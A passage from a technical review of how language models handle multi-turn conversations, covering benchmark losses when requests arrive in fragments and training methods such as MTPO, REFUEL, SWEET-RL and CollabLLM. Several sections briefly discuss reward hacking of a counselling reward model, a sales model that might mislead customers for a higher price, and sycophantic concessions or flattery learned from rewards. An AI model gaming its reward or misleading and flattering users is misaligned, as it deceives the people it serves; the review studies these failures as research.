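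The two explanations are mostly compatible. Laban and colleagues describe models that guess early and then build on their guesses, while Liu and colleagues offer a reason why the models guess and why nothing stops them. The mediator's success is consistent with both, because the second model never receives the earlier wrong answers. Under one of the generated rules, the mediator is supposed to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's replies.

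Another rule is to assume that a user is not satisfied with a solution unless they have explicitly approved it. This works well for the simulated user because its conversations end as soon as an answer is correct. Real people often move on to the next question without commenting on an answer they like, so some of the mediator's gain may not carry over to them.

The papers disagree about whether better training could solve the problem. Liu and colleagues argue that training alone cannot, because the user's messages leave out information that the model needs. That is true early in a conversation, but by the last turn of this test the user has supplied every piece, and models given those pieces in a single message do nearly as well as models given the original instruction. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) also report in *Found in Conversation* that training closed most of the gap on arithmetic in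 several small models.

It is also unclear whether real conversations go better or worse than the simulated ones. Laban and colleagues expect them to go worse, since real users misunderstand things, give up or never supply all the details. They cite an experiment in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat revealed all of it only 34% of the time. But real users can also object to a bad assumption as soon as they see it. Neither paper measures which effect is larger.

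### Newer models

The gap seems to have narrowed only slightly. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be overstated because the article describes the newer test as comparing split conversations with the single-message list, whereas the 39% is relative to the original instruction. Measured against the list, the older models lost about 36%.

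Liu and colleagues found no sign of progress in newer models. GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its score when the task was split across several turns, compared with 38% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. The researchers revealed the pieces in a fixed, logical order, so a jumbled sequence cannot explain the losses. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, both GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 struggled more as the user's changes became more complex.

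Voice assistants have the problem too. *SCB* (2026), a benchmark for speech models, found that four commercial systems from OpenAI and Google scored 5 to 25 percentage points lower when a request came in pieces than when it came all at once. The loss is not inevitable, since a system called LEGO scored 77.5% both ways.

GPT-5.2 does much better when the last message makes sense by itself, as in the test by Graf and colleagues. There it nearly matched its own single-turn answers, winning 47.6% of the comparisons, while GPT-5 Chat won 40.2%. GPT-5.2's heavy losses in the split tasks therefore probably come more from having to assemble a request from fragments than from being several turns into a chat.

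### Why the cause remains open

One would expect a model trained on turn-level rewards to guess early, as in the customer list example. Chen, Wu and Leskovec, citing earlier work, say that training for immediate next-turn rewards reinforces premature answers. But these tests, like those of pushback, do not isolate the effect of the optimisation horizon, so early guessing could have other causes.

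One possible cause is the training data. When ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, gave Laban and colleagues an outstanding paper award, it noted a gap between most of the data used in training and the way people use the models. Graf and colleagues show that training data can affect multi-turn performance without any reward. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 checkpoint to imitate 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations, and its win rate against its own single-turn answers rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. However, their test does not require a model to combine fragments of a request, so the same data might help less with the failures that Laban and colleagues found.

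A model may also be bad at separating the user's requirements from its own earlier text, whatever its rewards were. GPT-4o failed to recover 14 points even after a complete restatement, which suggests this kind of weakness. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that researchers have reduced the loss both by changing the training and by changing how the model handles its context. Neither result identifies the original cause, since new training can compensate for a weakness that came from elsewhere, and better context handling can hide a habit learned in training.

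Finally, some of the measured loss comes from the test itself. If the simulated user had objected to the chocolate croissant, the Llama model might well have dropped it and found the right total without any change to its training.

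## Training experiments: scoring whole conversations instead of single replies

Training experiments can vary how much of a conversation the reward covers, which tests of finished models cannot do. Two such experiments from 2024 established the approach that later work followed. Both used small models and had a language model play the user.

### Lessons with a simulated student

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues built a task called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution to a student model. Each student has a favourite way of learning that is initially hidden from the teacher. For example, one student likes lectures, while another wants hands-on activities and gets rude without them. The researchers used Gemini to generate sample lessons of roughly 10 to 15 turns,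 then fine-tuned small T5 models on them to play both roles. All later training started from the resulting teacher model.

To produce conversation-level labels, Gemini read two complete lessons and picked the better one. Its instructions described a good lesson as clear and enthusiastic, with a student who feels free to ask questions and disagree. The instructions presented these qualities as separate from whether the student understood the topic, so Gemini could pick a lively lesson that didn't teach much.

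The turn-level labels compared two possible replies at the same point in a lesson. Shani and colleagues made two kinds:

- Gemini read the lesson so far and judged which reply would lead to a better interaction. This is foresight approval, so it is a tougher baseline than ordinary chat training, where raters may not think ahead at all.
- The models continued the lesson to the end from each reply, and Gemini compared the two finished lessons. Each label still applies to one reply, but later events affect it, so training on these labels is not myopic.

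The researchers' own algorithm, *multi-turn preference optimisation* (MTPO), works in a loop:

1. The current teacher gives two complete lessons on the same topic.
2. A preference model, trained beforehand on Gemini's labels, reads both lessons and estimates the probability that the first is better.
3. A value model reads the lesson as it stood at each turn and predicts how well the finished lesson will do. Each reply's advantage depends on how far the lesson's prospects, and finally its result, rose or fell after that reply.
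4. The update makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. The updated teacher then gives two new lessons.

The Q-value of a reply is the chance that the finished lesson beats a new lesson by the current teacher π, minus the penalty for drift:

$$Q(s_t,y_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[P(s_{H+1}\succ \pi)-\alpha\sum_{j=t}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)[s_j]\;\Big|\;s_t,y_t\Big]$$

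KL measures how far the teacher's reply probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and α sets the size of the penalty. The exact form of the update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi(y\mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta Q(s,y)}$$

where η is the step size. Suppose two replies are equally likely under both the starting model and the current one, and their Q-values are 0.7 and 0.4. With η = 2, the update shifts the odds between them from 50–50 to about 65–35.

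MTPO compares lessons directly because a single score per lesson cannot represent circular preferences, such as a judge who prefers lesson A to B, B to C and C to A. Its target is a *Nash equilibrium*, here a teacher that no other teacher would beat more than half the time, once the penalty for drift is included. Shani and colleagues prove that the exact algorithm approaches this target, but the proof does not cover the neural-network version, which only approximates the update.

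The variant that worked best, MTPO-τ, generates lessons using a blend of the current teacher and the starting model. The researchers suspect the blend helps by producing more varied lessons, which makes the comparisons more informative. They also trained a conversation-level version of standard RLHF, in which a fixed reward model scores each finished lesson.

### How much did the longer horizon help?

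Gemini Ultra compared 1,000 lessons for each pair of methods. "Turn-level RLHF" here means training on the foresight labels, and the numbers are the percentages of comparisons that the first method won:

| Comparison | 770M parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ against turn-level RLHF | 72 | 95 |
| Conversation-level RLHF against turn-level RLHF | 55 | 82 |
| MTPO-τ against conversation-level RLHF | 71 | 86 |

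(The published table also lists the first comparison from the other side, where turn-level RLHF wins 7% at 3B. That would make MTPO-τ's share 93%.)

The second row is the fairest test of the longer horizon, because both methods use the same kind of reward model. The benefit is large at 3 billion parameters, but at 770 million it is small and may not be real. When Shani and colleagues repeated the 770-million-parameter comparison over three training runs with a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, the win rate was 60% with a standard deviation of 6 points.

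Most of MTPO-τ's lead at the smaller size therefore does not come from the length of the horizon. But its way of learning from preferences is not enough by itself, since Nash-MD, a turn-level algorithm of the same family, won only 37% of comparisons against turn-level RLHF. Shani and colleagues think the turn-level preference model was inaccurate and that Nash-MD followed its mistakes further than RLHF did.

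The labels based on finished lessons were no better than those based on Gemini's foresight. Under Flan-T5 XL, RLHF trained on the finished-lesson labels won 48.5% of comparisons against RLHF trained on the foresight labels, and lost to conversation-level RLHF by a similar margin. Information about later turns was evidently not enough. Shani and colleagues suggest that one reason is that these labels become outdated as the teacher changes. MTPO, by contrast, keeps collecting new lessons and updating its value model. Noise may also have contributed, since a different continuation could have reversed a label.

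Conversation-level training had a built-in advantage in this comparison because the judge used the same instructions that had produced the conversation-level labels, while the foresight labels came from modified instructions. The researchers defend this choice on the grounds that the goal of the task was to match Gemini's preferences. The results do show that training on a standard for whole lessons is a good way to meet that standard. But no person rated the lessons, and the experiment measured neither what a student had learned nor sycophancy, so a teacher that flattered its student into feeling comfortable might have done well.

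In a second task, Car Dealer, the model sells a car to a simulated customer and its reward is the sale price, so no judge of quality is needed. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 from comparisons alone. When the methods learned from a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO reached 58.6 and conversation-level RLHF reached 53.2. The 95% confidence intervals were ±0.2 or ±0.3. So a label that picks the better of two conversations can be nearly as useful as the price. But every method here used conversation-level feedback, so the task provides no evidence about turn-level reward. It also illustrates the safety concern, since the reward would be just as high if the dealer got the price by misleading the customer.

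### Two continuations from the same point

Gao and colleagues published the second experiment five months later. Their method, REFUEL, needs no value model. It starts from a standard problem in which the new model π should favour replies with high Q-values without moving too far from the current model πₜ. The solution is

$$\pi(y\mid s)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,y)}}{Z(s)}$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

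$$Q(s,y)=\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}+\ln Z(s)\right)$$

Calculating Z(s) would require a sum over every possible reply, which is hopeless. But Z(s) depends only on the transcript. If the model writes a second reply y′ to the same transcript, subtracting one equation from the other removes Z(s):

$$Q(s,y)-Q(s,y')=\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right)$$

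The Q-values are still unknown. To estimate their difference, the model and the simulated user finish the conversation once from each reply, and a reward model scores the two complete conversations as r and r′. The difference r − r′ is noisy, but on average it equals the difference in Q-values. REFUEL therefore minimises

$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right)-(r-r')\right]^2$$

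The best fit under squared error is the average, so the noise cancels out over many examples.

After the café owner objects to the $3,000 rent, the continuation that starts with the chatbot keeping its figure earns a reward of 3, while the one that starts with the concession earns 1. With η = 0.5, the target is to multiply the odds of the firm reply by e, or about 2.7. If the chatbot had been conceding 75% of the time, meeting that target would reduce the rate to about 52%. A rater's first impression of the apology would matter only if it affected the score of the whole conversation.

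### Fresh histories and later reward

REFUEL makes two changes. The model trains on histories from its own conversations, which addresses covariate shift, and each reply gets credit for how the conversation ends. Gao and colleagues also trained versions with only one of these changes, based on the single-turn methods DPO and REBEL. REBEL fits differences in reward in the same way as REFUEL.

All of them started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained on simulated conversations or dataset dialogues of up to five turns. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's conversations with those of the original model on 500 prompts. The win rates, in per cent, were:

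| Method | Histories from | Reward covers | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | dataset | last reply | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | own chats | last reply | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO | dataset | rest of chat | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL | dataset | last reply | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
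| REBEL | own chats | last reply | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL | dataset | rest of chat | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL | own chats | rest of chat | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

The last four rows separate the two effects. Compared with standard REBEL, fresh histories add 2.7 points to the average, later reward also adds 2.7, and the two together add 5.1. Standard REBEL's win rate falls from 60.0% at the first turn to 48.4% at the fifth, while REFUEL's rises slightly. Fresh histories alone remove most of that decline. At turn 5, the version with fresh histories and no later reward wins 57.8%, less than a point below REFUEL. Later reward makes more difference at turns 3 and 4, where it adds almost 5 points.

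With 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so small gaps between cells could be due to chance. The averages are more convincing because both changes also helped DPO and a third method, RLOO.

Some of the gain attributed to "later reward" may come from practising the earlier turns, because the versions with reward for the last reply trained only the final reply of each conversation, while the others trained replies at any turn. A cleaner test would train the model at every turn on its own histories but score each reply separately. Gao and colleagues did not include this version, which would best represent careful myopic training.

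When DPO and REBEL trained on replies from the dataset instead of new ones from the current model, they averaged 45.8% and 46.7%, both below the model they started from. For these two methods, generating new final replies made a bigger difference than fresh histories or later reward.

REFUEL also beat the much larger Llama 3.1 70B at turns 4 and 5, though the larger model was better on average, at 61.2%.

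Gao and colleagues ran a second test without a simulated user. They took the user's questions from existing dialogues and asked them in the same order, whatever the model replied. On UltraInteract, a set of reasoning dialogues, REFUEL won 79.6% of its comparisons, while REBEL with fresh histories and reward for the last reply won 73.4%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, REFUEL won 82.8% and the same version of REBEL won 80.2%.

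The user's questions were fixed in this test, so REFUEL cannot have gained by making a simulated user easier to please. It must have learned to give replies that led to better-rated answers of its own later in the conversation. This matters for the safety debate because at least some of the benefit of later reward seems available without rewarding influence over the user, although a model trained this way could still learn to exploit the reward model.

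Later reward lowered REBEL's win rate in one version of this test, on UltraInteract. With later reward and histories from the dataset, REBEL won only 34.4% of comparisons, less than half its win rate with reward for the last reply. Gao and colleagues do not explain the drop, but it suggests that a longer horizon does not always improve quality.

### One score for many replies

A conversation-level score does not show which reply deserves the credit, and some versions of GRPO do not distinguish between replies. The version in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives every reply in a conversation the same advantage.

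Suppose the café chatbot concedes on the $3,000 rent at turn two, corrects itself at turn six and ends with a score one point above the group's average. Both the concession and the correction get an advantage of +1. The mistaken credit for the concession should average out, because concessions will more often lead to bad advice and therefore lower scores, but this can take a lot of conversations.

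A simple model shows how the problem grows with length. Let the final reward be the sum of H independent contributions, one per reply, each with variance σ². For anyone trying to measure the effect of one reply, the other replies add noise with variance

$$(H-1)\,\sigma^2$$

In a ten-turn conversation, the noise has nine times the variance of the reply's own contribution. Measuring that contribution with the same precision takes about nine times as many conversations as it would if each had only two turns. Real replies affect one another, so the actual ratio may be higher or lower.

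REFUEL avoids some of this noise because its two continuations share everything before the reply being evaluated. The later turns still vary, and each training example needs two simulated continuations. CollabLLM, a method for training more collaborative assistants, also relies on simulated continuations.

Looking a few turns ahead is a compromise between scoring single replies and scoring whole conversations. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes training that simulates the turns after each reply and rewards the effect on the simulated user's state. The training worked best when it looked two turns ahead. A shorter horizon missed delayed effects, and a longer one added noise from later replies. With the same total number of simulated turns, scoring each reply from its own continuation also worked better than giving one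 score to a whole conversation. If this result holds elsewhere, developers may have little practical reason to use very long horizons in chat. However, even a two-turn horizon is long enough to reward a reply for changing the user's mood.

Scoring each turn separately does not always help, though. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) replaced a single advantage for the whole sequence with a separate one for each turn. The turn scores came from the language model simulating the user or the tools. Qwen3-4B's score on multi-turn tool use fell from 35.6 to 33.0, while its scores on the other two parts of the test hardly changed. The researchers call their formula naive, partly because it does not ensure that the advantages average to zero, so a better formula might have reversed the result.

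Developers can also score both single replies and whole conversations. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) describes sales agents that get a reward for the whole session and turn-level rewards based on fixed rules. The rules cover repetition, length, style and tone, which a program can check immediately. The session reward covers what can't be judged from a single reply.

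### A critic that knows the answer

Credit is easier to assign if the scorer knows what the user wanted. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tasks in which an agent and a simulated person work together. In the programming task, the agent gets a short description of a function but not the details, such as how to treat unusual inputs. It has up to ten rounds to ask about them. The simulated person can see a reference solution and answers in plain language. The agent succeeds only if its final code passes ten hidden tests.

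Training has two stages. First, a *critic*, a model that scores the agent's replies, learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one of which ended with a higher reward. The critic also sees the reference solution, c. It gives each reply a score A, and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_t A(s_t^+,y_t^+,c)-\beta\sum_t A(s_t^-,y_t^-,c)\right)$$

where the plus signs mark the better conversation. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the scores added up over turns. Nobody labels individual replies. If questions about unusual inputs tend to appear in successful conversations, the critic can fit the data by giving those questions higher scores.

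In the second stage, the agent writes 16 replies at each turn, and the critic ranks them. The algorithm picks one from the top half and one from the bottom half, then trains the agent on the pair with ordinary DPO. The agent never sees the reference solution. This training accounts for later turns because the critic learned its scores from how conversations ended.

The success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the programming task were:

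| Training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2 |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |

SWEET-RL matched GPT-4o at 40.4%. With a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, it still outperformed DPO on whole conversations, 45.6% to 41.8%.

The fourth row is the most relevant to credit assignment. Without the reference solution, scoring individual turns did worse than training on preferences between whole conversations, so the critic's advantage depended on seeing that solution. The critic also needed enough data. With 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO on whole conversations.

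Zhou and colleagues gave the reference solution to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained as a judge and asked it to choose the best reply at each turn. This helped a little, but the model often chose replies based on their length and format rather than on whether they would help the agent finish the task.

All the trained agents in this experiment learned from final outcomes, so the experiment compares ways of distributing conversation-level reward and cannot show how much worse a myopic agent would have done. It also requires a reference solution, which a programming task can have but a question like whether a woman should open a café does not.

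### Reward models that have mostly seen last replies

Open-ended conversations have no answer key, so a reward model usually has to score them. That model has often been trained on few pairs of conversations that differ before the last reply.

Li and colleagues developed MUSIC to produce pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. The method takes the opening of an existing dialogue and continues it twice, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns. In the good version, the assistant answers normally. In the bad version, it first rewrites each user request as a related but different one, then answers that. The transcript omits the rewritten requests, so it shows an assistant that keeps answering a slightly different request from the one the user made.

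The researchers added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters. To test it, they had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and used the reward model to pick one each time. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra data, and its preference generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test of reward models, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

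The improvement on RewardBench suggests that some of what the reward model learned had little to do with long conversations. This is plausible because a reader can recognise each bad reply in the new pairs by comparing it with the request just before it. The method does not deliberately create conversations in which every reply looks reasonable but an early concession spoils later advice. Li and colleagues had no comparison model trained on 31,000 extra pairs of the usual kind, so the gain may partly reflect more data. They used the reward model only to choose between replies and did not train a chat model on its scores.

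After finding reward hacking in their counselling model, Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model with about 15,000 new pairs that targeted the bad habits they had found. The reward model's accuracy on a test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A chat model trained with it, one reply at a time, developed mostly different bad habits.

Changing the score during training did help, in both single-turn and multi-turn training. Every five training steps, another language model checked a sample of replies for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and could add a new one to a list of penalties. A judge then checked every reply against the list. With these penalties, the score on the separate counselling test stayed high in the multi-turn run, where it had declined without them.

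## Training experiments: rewarding questions, revisions and later success

A rater who scores one reply at a time can undervalue a clarifying question, as the customer list example showed. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *COLLABLLM* by simulating the next few turns after each reply and scoring the reply on how those turns went.

### Looking a few turns ahead

In CollabLLM, the simulated user has a goal g that the assistant cannot see, such as a finished article or a working program. For a reply yₜ to the transcript sₜ, the *multiturn-aware reward* is

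$$\mathrm{MR}(s_t,y_t,g)=\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(s_t,\,y_t,\,f_w;\,g)\big]$$

where f_w is a simulated continuation of at most w turns, and R* scores the whole conversation up to the end of that continuation. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its instructions tell it to start with vague requests, make little effort and occasionally get things wrong. In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues set w to 2 and averaged three continuations for each reply. Setting w to 0 gives an ordinary immediate reward.

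The score for a conversation c has three parts:

$$R^*(c;g)\approx S(c,g)-\min\{\lambda N(c),\,1\}+E(c)$$

S measures task success by comparing the latest answer with a reference solution. N is the number of tokens the user reads and writes, and λ sets the penalty per token. For coding and maths, the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens. E is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement.

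In one coding example, the user asks for a function that tokenises a text file (splits it into words) with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The original Llama model immediately writes code that also converts the text to lower case and deletes punctuation and common words such as "the", which the user didn't request. The user later objects, but the final program is still wrong. The trained model first asks which tokeniser the user prefers and how to handle errors, and its final program passes every test.

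The two opening replies rank differently under different scores:

- A language model judging helpfulness preferred the code, which looked more complete.
- Task success alone gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no program.
- All three parts of R* together, with no continuation, slightly favoured the question for its efficiency and engagement.
- With a simulated continuation, the question scored much higher, especially when w was 2 or 3, because the user's answer led to a correct program.

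In this example, an immediate reward with the right components already ranked the question first. DPO uses only the ranking of two replies, so its label would have been the same with or without the continuation. However, a noisy judge can more easily reverse a small lead.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for three tasks: reproducing the content of an article from the website Medium, coding, and solving difficult maths problems. They compared it with the original model and with the same model under instructions to ask questions. The version that learned through DPO on newly simulated conversations achieved these results:

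| Task | Measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Similarity to the real article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Article | Interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Coding | Programs that pass (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Coding | Interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths | Correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Maths | Interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

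The paper reports that task scores improved by an average of 18.5% over the better baseline, and interactivity scores by 46.3%. These are relative gains from low starting points. For example, the trained model solved 33 of the 200 maths problems, and the prompted model solved 25. The interactivity scores partly measure what the training rewarded, since the reward included a rating for engagement and an assistant gets top marks on the interactivity rubric if it asks all the relevant questions.

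For the article task, Wu and colleagues also trained models on three immediate rewards. Rewards that covered the next one, two or three turns led to better articles, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than any of the immediate rewards. Wider windows generally helped but took more computation, so Wu and colleagues chose two turns as a compromise. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, two turns was the best setting.

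The comparison between w = 0 and the longer windows nearly isolates the effect of the horizon, because the reward's components stay the same. However, the models may have trained on different conversations, because high-scoring replies in CollabLLM's data become part of the history for later examples. GPT-4o-mini also played the user in both training and testing, and a score based on its next turns can reward replies that merely make this simulated user easier to please.

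### More questions, needed or not

A model that learns to ask questions may also ask when the request is clear. Wu and colleagues tested their coding-trained model on questions about short stories. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents, then goes home. The question "Where did they go when they left?" is ambiguous because "left" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child.

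The original model asked for clarification on 16.3% of ambiguous questions, and the trained model did so on 52.8%. But the trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. It answered 72.3% of clear questions directly, down from 90.4%, and asked for clarification on the rest.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often people are ambiguous. If a missed clarification and an unnecessary question are equally bad, the trained model makes the right choice more often only when the share of ambiguous questions is above

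$$\frac{90.4-72.3}{(52.8-16.3)+(90.4-72.3)}\approx 0.33$$

For someone who usually writes clear requests, the original model would be less annoying.

### Tests with people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of fiction with an assistant. Each person had at least eight exchanges with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The original model's ratings fell between turns six and nine, while CollabLLM's rose over the conversation. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and a CollabLLM user complained of having to repeat information.

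These results are more persuasive than scores from a simulated user, but they do not show that the longer horizon caused the improvement. No participant used a model trained on the same tasks with immediate reward. Such a model might also have pleased people more than the original did, because it had practised helping with articles or been rewarded for being engaging.

A later study, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the simulated user matters a great deal. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on scores for whole conversations of up to five exchanges. They changed only the simulated user and kept the judges and the algorithm the same. Then 283 people compared the assistants' replies side by side while working on a piece of writing.

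One assistant was trained in conversations with an ordinary language model playing the user. Its average score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the original assistant in only 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. When the simulator had first been trained to imitate real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant to the original in 58.1% of comparisons. Language models playing users tend to write cooperative, well-organised messages, so the first assistant had little practice with the vague or confusing messages that people send.

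Both assistants learned from scores for whole conversations, so a longer horizon seems to help little when the simulated future turns are unrealistic. The study does not isolate the effect of the horizon, because no participant tried an assistant trained on single replies. CollabLLM's simulator was also a role-playing model, and people preferred the assistant trained with it to the original, so such simulators can sometimes help.

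### Models that repeat a wrong answer

An assistant also has to revise its work when its first answer is wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning on single answers can make models worse at this. They gave models several attempts at a problem and counted *effective answers*, meaning answers the model had not already given.

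In every pair of models compared, the one trained with single-turn reinforcement learning gave a smaller share of effective answers. The share fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for one with 1.5 billion. It fell less for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, from 57.6% to 51.7%. The researchers also trained a model themselves, and in about 70% of the cases where it failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

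They explain this by the way training concentrates a model's probability on a few answers. Let q(y) be the probability of answer y, and H(q) the entropy of these probabilities, measured with natural logarithms. Two independent attempts give the same answer with probability

$$\sum_y q(y)^2\;\ge\;e^{-H(q)}$$

so lower entropy guarantees more repetition. A model that gives one wrong answer 93% of the time, and ignores being told to try again, will repeat it five times in a row in about 70% of cases. This explanation concerns how sharply training has narrowed the model's answers. A longer horizon would not necessarily prevent that.

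Their remedy turns ordinary maths questions into short conversations. After a wrong answer, the software adds a message such as "Try again", and the model has up to five attempts. If it succeeds on attempt n, after T attempts containing E different answers, the reward is

$$\gamma^{\,n}-\lambda\left(1-\frac{E}{T}\right)$$

With γ = 0.5, a correct first answer receives a reward of 0.5 and a correct second answer receives 0.25. If every attempt fails, the model receives only the penalty, which is 0.8λ for giving the same answer five times. PPO passes the final reward back to earlier attempts, so training optimises over the whole exchange.

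Training with "try again" raised the rate of success within five attempts for all five models, by 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points over single-turn reinforcement learning on the same maths questions. For Qwen2.5 3B, the rate rose from 79.7% to 88.5%, and its success on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, rose from 66.8% to 85.2%. But MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeats an answer can find the right one by elimination. When the test allowed only one attempt, multi-turn training had little or no advantage.

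Liu and colleagues also compared training with limits of one, five and ten attempts. Five and ten both did better than one, but ten was no better than five. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of history from the effect of reward, because a model limited to one attempt never has a failed answer in its history and never receives credit for a later success. In another comparison, all the models had five attempts, but some received a blank message instead of "try again". Peak success was more than 8% higher with "try again", so the content of the history contributed even when the number of attempts was the same.

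### Learning to revise with a one-turn horizon

The missing control would show a model its failed attempts but reward only its next answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, starting from the split-instruction test. Using GPT-4o, they traced more than 70% of the failures they examined to the model's own earlier replies.

In one conversation, a user asked for the total cost of John's physical therapy. John had two sessions a week for six weeks, each lasting two hours, at $125 an hour. Before the user gave the price, the model invented an insurer that covered 80% of the cost. It kept this assumption in its final answer and gave $600 instead of $3,000.

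Chen and colleagues trained models on about 500 such histories each. They chose cases where the model did better with all the details in one message than at the end of the conversation. The earlier turns were fixed text, and training changed only the final reply, y. Its reward was

$$R=V(y)+\frac{1}{8}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_0(y_i\mid x_{\text{full}},\,y_{<i})\right)^{1/n}$$

V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term, the *single-turn anchor*, is an average of the probabilities the original model π₀ would have given each token yᵢ if it had received the full instruction, x_full, in one message. π₀ should give the insurance discount a low probability, because nothing in the user's instructions suggests it. The factor of 1/8 ensures that a correct reply always gets a higher reward than an incorrect one.

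For comparison, they trained other models with ordinary GRPO, using only V. The percentages of maths problems solved when details arrived gradually were:

| Model | Before training | Reward for the final answer | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 |

Both methods have a horizon of one turn. Rewarding only the final answer raised scores by 7 to 17 percentage points, and the anchor added another 4 to 8. Models can therefore learn to recover from their earlier mistakes without any later reward, if training includes conversations that contain mistakes.

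The anchored models also improved on split coding tasks, although they were trained only on maths. Using the anchor without V worked about as well as using both, so the anchor alone could help with tasks that have no automatic check. The method requires a model that can already do the task when given the full instruction.

CollabLLM did not help on these split instructions. It solved 43.3% of the maths problems, compared with 44.3% for the original Llama 3.1 8B and 65.4% with the anchor. But this comparison favours the anchor, which had trained on similar maths conversations. The simulated user also eventually supplies every detail, so a model gains little by asking for one.

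Chen and colleagues also trained and tested their models on conversations in which the user gives some wrong numbers and then corrects them. Ordinary GRPO and the anchor both improved the results for all four models. But the user's corrections are always right in this experiment, and "Try again" in Liu's experiment always follows a wrong answer, so neither experiment gives a model practice in defending a correct answer. Such training might even make a chatbot more likely to abandon a sound rent estimate when the café owner objects.

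### Rewarding questions without looking ahead

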